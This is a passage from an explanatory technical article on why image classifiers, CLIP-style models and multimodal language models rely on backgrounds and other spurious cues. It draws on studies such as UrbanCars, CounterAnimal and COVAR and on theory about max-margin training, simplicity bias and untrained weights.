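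Probability theory shows how much weight that evidence deserves. If the object and background are independent once the class is known, then

$$\text{final odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{object factor}\times\text{background factor}$$

where each factor is how many times more likely that part of the picture is under one class than under the other. Suppose a distant dark shape on a beach could be a cow or a seal, and both were equally likely beforehand. The shape favours "cow" by 3 to 1, but beaches are 50 times as common behind seals. The odds are then about 17 to 1 for "seal", and relying mainly on the background is correct. In a sharp photograph, the shape might favour "cow" by 10,000 to 1. The background still counts for the same factor of 50, but the odds are now 200 to 1 for "cow".

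The defence is therefore strongest when the object is unclear, and much weaker when a classifier changes its classification of an object in plain view. Xiao and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs contain an object a person can recognise, and conclude that their networks depended on backgrounds more than people do. Pasting may have made some objects harder to recognise, but that would affect the same-class pictures as well.

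The background factor must also hold where people use the classifier. On a farm by the sea, cows may be as common on the beach as seals. The correct factor there is 1, and a classifier that still applies 50 will mistake many cows for seals when the view is poor. Ordinary test pictures don't reveal the error, because they usually come from the same source as the training pictures. This makes some evidence in favour of context hard to interpret. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), for example, the best average AUC, 0.794, came from a network trained on complete X-rays rather than on X-rays masked to the lungs. The area outside the lungs could have supplied useful anatomy or the same kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, and a test on X-rays from the same collection can't show which.

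Testing at another hospital helps, but it isn't always decisive. When Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from a different collection, those trained on complete pictures scored higher than those trained on the lungs alone for an enlarged heart (0.72 against 0.58), effusion (0.72 against 0.53) and pneumonia (0.62 against 0.55). This suggests that some of the information outside the lungs is genuine. However, all the test pictures were complete, a kind that the networks trained on the lungs alone had not been trained on.

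Evidence can also be statistically sound but useless for a particular decision. In Zech and colleagues' data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for patients from Mount Sinai as for patients from the NIH. The hospital is therefore a very strong clue for ranking patients from both hospitals in one list, but it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, whose patients all come from the same hospital.

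Testing a network at a new hospital might not reveal that it relies on some misleading cues. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Since hospitals everywhere do this, a network that detects the tube could be accurate at any of them. But Zech and colleagues point out that a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department doesn't have a tube yet, so the network might miss the collapsed lung.

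## Do larger models trained on web data rely on the background less?

Most of the networks in the experiments above learned from labelled collections such as ImageNet, while many newer models learn from hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned web pictures. Larger models make fewer mistakes when the background is unusual, but they also make fewer mistakes on ordinary backgrounds. There is little evidence that backgrounds cause a smaller share of their remaining errors, even though web data on this scale should include plenty of objects in unusual settings, such as cows on beaches.

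### How CLIP matches pictures to words

CLIP, the best known of these models, combines two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training makes each picture's list more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a picture, someone writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the model chooses the class whose sentence is most similar to the picture. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write the rule as

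$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\bigl(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\bigr)$$

where $\phi_I$ is the image network, $\phi_T$ the text network and $t_c$ the sentence for class $c$. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This use of a model is called zero-shot, because the model needs no training on the classes in question.

Nothing in this procedure separates the object from the background, and a caption doesn't say which pixels each word refers to. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" contain snow, the image network can match them to their captions partly by detecting snow. Suppose, for simplicity, that the similarity is a sum of contributions from the animal and the scenery:

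| | "polar bear" | "brown bear" |
|---|---|---|
| The bear itself | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Snow | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Bear on snow** | **0.24** | **0.20** |
| **Bear on grass** | **0.21** | **0.22** |

The model names the polar bear correctly on snow and gets it wrong on grass, although the animal looks the same.

CLIP also makes mistakes that depend on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to only the background of photographs of loggerhead turtles. A CLIP model's accuracy fell by 53.8 percentage points, compared with 30.8 for a vision transformer of the same design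 without CLIP's training and 73.8 for a ResNet-50. This result covers only one class, so it isn't enough to show which kind of training is better.

Web collections can also contain cues that nobody expected. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and found the same in LAION, a web collection used to train CLIP models. When they added a similar watermark to every picture in ImageNet's validation set, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while three CLIP models lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points. However, a large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet lost 6.2 points and a larger one lost 3.5, so the CLIP models' smaller losses may be due more to the size and design of the networks than to web data. The CLIP models still used the watermark, since their accuracy on cartons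 was 12 to 16 points higher when it was present.

### 194 models on UrbanCars

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a test with two misleading cues, the background and a second object. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene, with the second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, pasted to its right. The classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. There are two kinds each of car, background and second object, which makes eight groups of pictures. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the eight groups.

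A misleading background and a misleading second object reduce accuracy far more together than separately. In the UrbanCars training set, each of these cues matches the car in 95% of pictures. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars lost 8.3 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading, 10.1 when only the second object was, and 61.4 when both were. This pattern can arise if the classifier simply adds up the evidence from the car and the two cues. If the car contributes 3 to the margin and each cue adds or subtracts 2, one misleading cue leaves the margin at 3, because the other cue cancels it. Two misleading cues lower the margin to −1, which makes the prediction wrong. Li and colleagues warn that worst-group accuracy mainly reflects the groups in which both cues mislead, so it doesn't measure reliance on the background alone.

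Sarridis and colleagues used UrbanCars to compare 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (learned numbers). They tested the models zero-shot, meaning without training them on UrbanCars, so any bias must come from the original training data. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a misleading cue for hair colour. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

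| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are clearly more accurate on ImageNet, but size hardly predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. A high ImageNet score doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy either. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups.

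Because newer models tend to differ in several ways, Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the network changed. On ImageNet, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on average and was better in 25 of the 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, it scored 4.2 points lower on average, though it was better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one.

Most of that average loss comes from SigLIP and SigLIP2, related models trained on a Google collection called WebLI. The larger model scored 14.9 points lower on average in the nine comparisons involving them, and about 1.5 points higher in the other 17. The results also don't change steadily with size. Across four sizes of CLIP trained on the same two billion pictures, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then to 70.0% and 78.4%. This is good evidence that size doesn't reliably help on this test, but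 much weaker evidence that it hurts.

### Is the background to blame?

Sarridis and colleagues' results for separate groups of pictures suggest that the second object is the main reason model size stops helping. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car and 0.49 when only the background was misleading. It fell to 0.25 when only the second object was misleading and to 0.16 when both were. They conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps when the context matches the car. If that were true of backgrounds, a misleading background should have weakened the correlation much more than it did.

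A model can have low worst-group accuracy without using either cue. If it used only the car but mistook 40% of country cars for urban ones, it would score 60% on its worst group. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much accuracy falls when a cue changes. The wording of the class sentences could also cause models to mistake country cars for urban ones. The country cars in UrbanCars include vans, but Sarridis and colleagues described country cars to the models only as trucks, jeeps and pickups. With a larger set of sentences, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

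The pictures are also artificial, and worst-group accuracy, unlike ImageNet-9's background gap, includes any errors caused by the pasting itself.

Training data predicted the results better than model size did. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of about two billion pictures, averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole 25-point difference to curation. Their other averages make this doubtful:

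| Collection | Curation | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Filtered, then enhanced | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Filtered | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 62.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative because DataComp selects its pictures from the same pools that CommonPool leaves unfiltered, and the averages are identical. The models also differ in design, so the table can't rule out a benefit from curation, but 25 points is the most favourable comparison available.

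### Animals in unusual places

CounterAnimal tests the same kind of model with real photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which a CLIP model was most accurate in an "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate in a "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

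Choosing the groups by one model's accuracy exaggerates that model's drop, which averaged 30.2 points. For the other CLIP models, the drop ranged from 9.4 to 24.2 points. Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops, but the test selects backgrounds that lower CLIP's accuracy, so it doesn't compare the two kinds of training fairly.

Wang and colleagues found that larger models were more robust and that adding more training pictures didn't help. Sarridis and colleagues report the reverse. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at rejecting misleading pictures. The table shows accuracy for models all trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from these accuracies.

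| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

An unusual background lowers the larger models' accuracy by less than half as many percentage points, but it still multiplies their error rate by about 1.9. The larger models make fewer errors of every kind, so they are the better choice for someone who wants a model that works on grass as well as snow. But the figures don't show that they have learned to pay less attention to the background relative to the animal.

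### Do unusual backgrounds cause the errors?

Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on the background, as does *SwordBench* (2026). But photographs with different backgrounds often differ in other ways too. In CounterAnimal, the easy vultures are in the sky and the hard ones are in trees, so most of the easy ones are presumably flying with their wings spread. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) retested the models on the animals isolated from their backgrounds. The gaps between the easy and hard groups were still about 10% and 6% for two strong CLIP models, and the missing backgrounds can't explain those gaps.

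Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find the source of each error. Their method, cluster importance, works as follows:

1. Group the picture's patches into clusters according to how the model represents them. In their examples there are seven clusters, which might correspond to the animal, water and sky.
2. For one cluster at a time, prevent the model from attending to its patches in any layer.
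3. Record how far the similarity between the picture and the class sentence falls.
4. Colour each cluster by its share of the total fall.

The method needs no fill colour, and it blocks the hidden patches from the first layer onwards, so other patches can't pass on information from them. For each wrong answer, Agarwal and colleagues made a map for the class the model had chosen. They outlined the object with a separate program and checked whether the map overlapped more with the object or the background. If it overlapped more with the object, they asked GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

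The tested CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of easy photographs and 46.6% of hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or 6.7% overall. Confusion between similar-looking classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, accounted for 60.4% of the errors. On ImageNet, the background caused 9.1% of the errors.

These are shares of errors. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors rise from about 2.0% in the easy group to 3.4% in the hard group. That is a large relative increase, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups.

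However, the method probably underestimates the background's role. In the invented example of the polar bear on grass, the bear contributes 0.19 of the 0.22 similarity to "brown bear". Cluster importance would therefore attribute the error to the bear, and GPT-4o's explanation would presumably be that the two kinds of bear look alike. Yet replacing the grass with snow would have corrected the answer. The method finds the region that provides most of the evidence for the wrong class, but when similar classes have close scores, a small contribution from the background can determine the answer. Showing the model the same animal on a different background can reveal this effect, which a heat map can't detect.

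### Changing the background and the object's size

Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, COVAR, includes such changes. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image editor, Emu2, to give each picture 20 new backgrounds, which produced 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each of these, with changes that included different sizes and viewpoints, bringing the total to 396,000.

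The new backgrounds lowered the same CLIP model's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Part of the loss may come from flaws in the editing, and COVAR has no equivalent of ImageNet-9's backgrounds from the right class to check this. Measured by cluster importance, the background caused 15.6% of the errors. Averaged over all the pictures with railway tracks, the model's predictions had trains among the most common answers, even though most of the pictures showed something else.

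The background caused a much larger share of errors when the object was shrunk, between 28% and 51% across the 18 models tested. A smaller object provides less evidence, so the background has more influence on the answer. One model recognised an African elephant on a railway track but classified it as a freight car when the elephant was smaller in the frame.

COVAR also allows a comparison of model sizes. For three models trained on LAION-2B, multiplying each error rate by the background's share of errors gives the percentage of all pictures that the model got wrong because of the background:

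| Model | New background | Smaller object |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 6.8% | 21.7% |

The largest model does slightly better with small objects and no better otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues recommend curated training data instead, but their evidence for this is weak. Among the large ViT-L/14 models, the background caused 15.7% of errors after training on either of two curated collections and 16.9% after training on LAION-2B.

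Smaller patches look more promising. For models trained on DataComp-1B, reducing the patch width from 32 pixels to 16 cut the background's share of errors from 50.7% to 30.5% when the object was small. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues also found that models with the larger patches did worse in six of seven matched comparisons, by 6.8 points on average.

### Objects that the scene suggests

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can report an object that isn't there because the rest of the scene suggests it. In an example from *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the model LLaVA described a nonexistent bench in a photograph of a skateboarder. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal representation of the picture already gave "bench" a high probability at some patches, so the mistake may have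 begun while the model was processing the picture, not while it was writing the answer.

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such errors. They took pairs of objects that often appear together in photographs, erased one with an image editor and asked about the missing object. For example, they removed the wheels from a skateboard and asked whether there were wheels beneath it. This part of the test has 1,595 pictures and 19,140 questions. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of four series, and each model's name includes its number of parameters in billions. It gives the percentage of correct answers when the models replied directly and when they reasoned step by step first.

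| Smaller and larger model | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 and 27 | 43.2 → 48.0 | 47.4 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 and 32 | 50.1 → 64.5 | 50.3 → 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 72 | 47.0 → 55.6 | 49.3 → 47.2 |
| InternVL2.5, 8 and 26 | 38.6 → 48.3 | 33.0 → 44.8 |

The larger model did better in all four series when answering directly, but in only two when reasoning. Even the best result was 64.5% of questions correct.

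These error rates would be lower with neutral questions. Some questions assume that the missing object is present. One asks what the skateboard's wheels are made of and offers "there are no wheels" as the last option. A model might choose "rubber" because the question implies that there are wheels, not because the skateboard led it to detect them. Zhou and colleagues also tested only models that anyone can download.

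*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among others, and found that models systematically misclassify objects that don't fit their surroundings. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on questions about several pictures at once, some with a misleading context. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, still made errors, and their weaknesses varied by task. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unknown how often the scene causes errors in those models.

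Researchers are also trying to remove such associations, either by making a trained model unlearn them (*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026) or by training representations that ignore the background (*Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, 2026).

### Traces of the camera

Web-trained models can also pick up faint traces that cameras and image files leave across the whole picture, which depend on the lens, the exposure and the amount of JPEG compression. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that image networks register these traces because they help predict the label or caption. Among about 40 million LAION pictures with recorded camera settings, those with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure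 time.

To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training pictures with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each class one combination and varied how often its pictures used it. When the settings were unrelated to the class, a simple classifier could barely recover them from the trained network's representation. As the link between settings and class grew stronger, the settings became easier to recover, and so did the camera's make and aperture, which the researchers hadn't manipulated. A strong link also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the network had learned to rely on compression instead of content.

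They then trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with caption topics. In the network trained on the strongest correlation, camera type most disrupted searches for pictures with the same content. That network was also the worst of the three at recognising objects. Unlike the JPEG experiment, this one used correlations that already exist on the web, though the researchers strengthened or weakened them by selecting pictures.

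Comparing the object with the background can't isolate camera traces, because both contain them. The same is true of the possible scanner traces in chest X-rays. A new background brings traces from another camera, so a drop in accuracy after a background swap could come partly from the change of camera. Real photographs have the same problem if people use different equipment in different places. A phone can probably photograph a beetle on someone's hand, but a vulture in the sky usually needs a long lens. Stojnić and colleagues didn't test CounterAnimal, but recording the camera as well as the background would show whether camera differences account for any of its accuracy gap.

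## Why does training make a classifier sensitive to the background?

Training adjusts a network's weights until it labels the training pictures correctly, whichever parts of them it uses. This can leave the network sensitive to the background for two reasons, which need different remedies. If the background predicts the label, as snow does for polar bears, the network learns to use it. If the background doesn't predict the label, training may never adjust the weights that connect it to the network, so they keep their random starting values. Removing the correlation between backgrounds and labels eliminates the first cause, but it can't correct leftover random weights, which can remain even when there is no correlation.

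### Why small weights favour the background

A simple example is a classifier that reduces each picture to two numbers, an object cue and a background cue (grass or sand). The label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The object cue equals $y$, and the background cue equals $2y$. The classifier multiplies the cues by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results to get a score, and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The score times $y$ serves as the margin, and it equals $w_1+2w_2$ for every picture.

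The weights (1, 0) give every picture a margin of 1 without using the background. The weights (0.2, 0.4) give the same margin with a Euclidean length of 0.45 instead of 1, the shortest possible for that margin. With the shorter weights, a cow on grass scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, but a cow on sand scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier classifies it as a camel.

Ordinary training leads to the shorter weights. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$ here, and every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at zero, the background weight stays twice the object weight however long training lasts. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on a general version of this result. When a linear classifier can separate the training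 pictures perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns its weights towards the shortest ones that give every picture a margin of at least 1. These weights are called the max-margin solution.

The weights (0.2, 0.4) are also the most robust solution as measured by whole-image L2 radius, which is the margin divided by the length of the weights. Their radius is 2.24, compared with 1 for (1, 0). But their background radius is 2.5, while that of (1, 0) is infinite. Swapping grass for sand changes the background cue by 4, which is enough to flip the first classifier's answer.

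### Exceptions and memorisation

Suppose the training set also contains one cow on sand, with cues (1, −2). Its margin is $w_1-2w_2$. Both this and $w_1+2w_2$ can reach 1 only if $w_1$ is at least 1. The shortest weight vector that meets both conditions is (1, 0), so adding this one image stops the classifier from relying on the background.

That changes if the network can recognise the exception by a quirk of that picture. Suppose each exception has an extra number, equal to 4 in that picture and 0 in all others, with its own weight. The table shows the shortest weights that still give every training picture a margin of 1.

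| Training pictures | Object weight | Background weight | Score of a new cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All backgrounds match | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| One exception, no quirk | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One exception with a quirk | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Four exceptions, each with a quirk | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

When the training set contains only one exception, the classifier memorises it, so it labels every training picture correctly but still gets the next cow on sand wrong. Memorising four exceptions would take more weight than using the cow itself, so training favours using the cow.

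The quirks can be random noise. In pictures with many pixels, the noise patterns of any two pictures are nearly perpendicular, so weights that match one picture's noise raise its margin a lot and barely change the margins of the others. Puli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label, another was ten times as large but matched the label only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. A linear classifier fitted all the training examples. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the large cue matched the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

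They also prove that this is typical. If exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, and the misleading cue and the number of noise dimensions are both large enough, the max-margin classifier almost always relies more on the misleading cue than on the reliable one. It then does worse than guessing on new exceptions. The proof covers classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, so the model doesn't have to be oversized for this to happen.

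Larger models can still make more errors on rare combinations. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on Waterbirds and CelebA, giving rare combinations more weight to offset their rarity. On CelebA, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training picture had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit every training picture, while models that did fit them all had at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size.

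The two-number example shows why the extra weight stops working. Counting the one exception a hundred times wouldn't change the third row of the table, because its margin is already 1. Sagawa and colleagues got a better result by discarding pictures from the common groups until all groups were the same size. Larger models then did better on the worst group too, with an error of 15.1% on CelebA, even though they were trained on only 3.4% of the training data.

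Unlike the theorem of Puli and colleagues, theirs assumes that the object cue is noisy, meaning that the object is unclear in a fixed share of the pictures. A classifier that uses the object has to memorise all of those pictures, whereas one that uses the background has to memorise only the exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background. If exceptions are rare enough (fewer than one in 2,001, in the theorem), using the background requires less memorisation, and a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of the group on which it does worst.

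Puli and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the loss. A classifier that relies on the background has larger margins on matching pictures than on exceptions, so they penalised margins that grew too large. Four versions of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. The max-margin preference therefore seems to explain some of the reliance on the background. The penalty can't remove that reliance if every training background matches, since (0.2, 0.4) already gives all the pictures the same margin.

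Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find another source. They study linear networks trained to minimise squared error, on data that falls into clusters, such as waterbirds on water. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the weight the network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\,\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\,\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

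where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the training data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\bar\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. With centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 2.5% gets 0.05. With no variance, both get 1. Common combinations of bird and background therefore dominate because pictures within a cluster differ from one another, even though squared error has no max-margin preference. Lim and colleagues show that this can persist when a penalty controls the margins.

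### Simple cues before complex ones

In the two-number example, the cow and the grass are equally easy to detect. In photographs, a patch of green is probably easier to learn than the shape of a cow, and there is evidence that training favors simpler features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. They analyze a network with one hidden layer and many inputs, of which two each predict the class perfectly and the rest are useless. The simple input needs only one threshold to separate the classes. The complex input needs two, because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides of it. They prove that training makes the network rely on the simple input, while its weights on the complex one barely move from their starting values. This happens even when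 the classes lie much closer together on the simple input, so that relying on it gives a smaller margin. The max-margin preference can't explain this result, though Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity can't explain why a network favors one of two equally simple cues.

Shah and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on pictures made by stacking an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and two other networks classified these pictures perfectly. Replacing the photographs at random hardly changed their accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. When a single adversarial perturbation was built to fool DenseNet121 on many pictures, 99.3% of the perturbation was on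 the digit.

A network can rely on the simple cue even when it is less reliable. In another test on artificial data, fully connected networks used a simple input that allowed at most 95% accuracy and ignored complex inputs that allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple input reached 100%. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) similarly reports that a cue's "availability", roughly how easily a network can pick it up, can outweigh how well it predicts the label. It also found that standard vision networks use non-core features more than the statistics of the data justify.

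These experiments don't show that backgrounds are simpler than objects, which Shah and colleagues present as a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) come closer to testing real backgrounds in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They count a background as simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when it is mostly one shade of blue. When they altered the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, a linear model's output depended less on the background the more evenly they spread its variation.

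### Weights that training never changes

None of this explains sensitivity to a background that is the same in every picture. The clearest case is a pixel that is always black, with the value 0, like many near the edges of MNIST digits. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes $z=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$, and the gradient of the loss $L$ for one of its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_j$$

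If $x_j$ is 0 in every training picture, this gradient is 0 at every step, and $w_j$ keeps its random starting value. The weight has no effect while the pixel is 0, but it can affect the classifier's output if someone changes the pixel.

Changing one pixel has little effect, but an attacker can change many. A network with 784 inputs often starts with weights drawn with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.036. If the attacker changes 100 always-black pixels by 0.3 each, $z$ shifts by about 0.11 when the changes are random and by about 0.86 when they all push $z$ in the same direction (allowing negative pixel values, for simplicity). This may partly explain why Rothberg and colleagues' attack on the outer pixels of MNIST was so effective.

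A network like this is sensitive to the border but doesn't rely on it in either of the other senses. It can't identify the digit from the border alone, and painting the border black has no effect because it is already black.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) generalise the argument from single pixels to combinations of pixels in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their only assumption about the data is that all the training data lies in a subspace, which leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions empty. An empty dimension could be a pixel that is always black, or the difference between two pixels that always have the same value. Their network has $m$ hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent trains the first layer with the two-class cross-entropy loss, while the output weights stay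 fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$.

For any picture in the subspace that activates $k$ of the hidden units, they prove that the gradient of the score along the empty dimensions has, with high probability, a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the units are active and half the dimensions are empty, the gradient has a length of 0.35. If it stayed that large, a perturbation of length 2.8 would cancel a score of 1. By comparison, an image with 784 values of about 1 has a length of 28.

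A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the label can change, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that changes it. Its length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's score and $k'$ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current answer. The perturbation points along the same line for every picture, and only its sign and length depend on the picture. The theorem requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which is very restrictive. With 784 inputs, it covers no more than three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof, and the gradient theorem doesn't need the condition.

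Real data only approximately fits the assumption. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions contain 95% of the variance, as do 216 of the 3,072 in CIFAR-10. The data still varies a little in the remaining dimensions, so training changes the weights there slowly instead of leaving them untouched.

### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation

Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to start training with smaller weights. The gradient along the empty dimensions is proportional to the size of the starting weights, so halving those weights halves the gradient. The second is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Weights with no other gradient then shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, they retain 61% of their starting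 size after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000.

In a test on a three-layer network and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, the smaller the first layer's starting weights were, the larger a perturbation had to be to change the label. This was true both along the empty dimensions and when the attack could use any direction. Attacks confined to the 32 dimensions that contained data stayed about as easy. Smaller starting weights therefore correct leftover random weights but not weights that the network has learned.

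L2 regularisation can make a model rely more on a predictive background. In the two-number example, the penalty on squared weights makes (0.2, 0.4) preferable to (1, 0). Bombari and Mondelli prove a version of this for linear regression on normally distributed data. With plenty of data and no penalty, the model learns almost no link between the background and the label. Increasing the penalty makes the model use the background more, at least up to the strength that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data. Only a much stronger penalty reduces this use, by shrinking all the outputs. They also show that a very wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves as if it had such a penalty even when it has none. However, Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger L2 regularisation lowered worst-group error in large models when they also gave the rare groups extra weight. The effect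 of L2 regularisation on predictive backgrounds therefore depends on the rest of the training.

### Rounding MNIST pixels to black or white

Another way to protect an always-black border is to round each pixel to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, before the network receives it. A black pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, so the leftover weight on it has no effect. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding changes them little. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that rounding makes a classifier robust to L-infinity perturbations of up to about 0.5.

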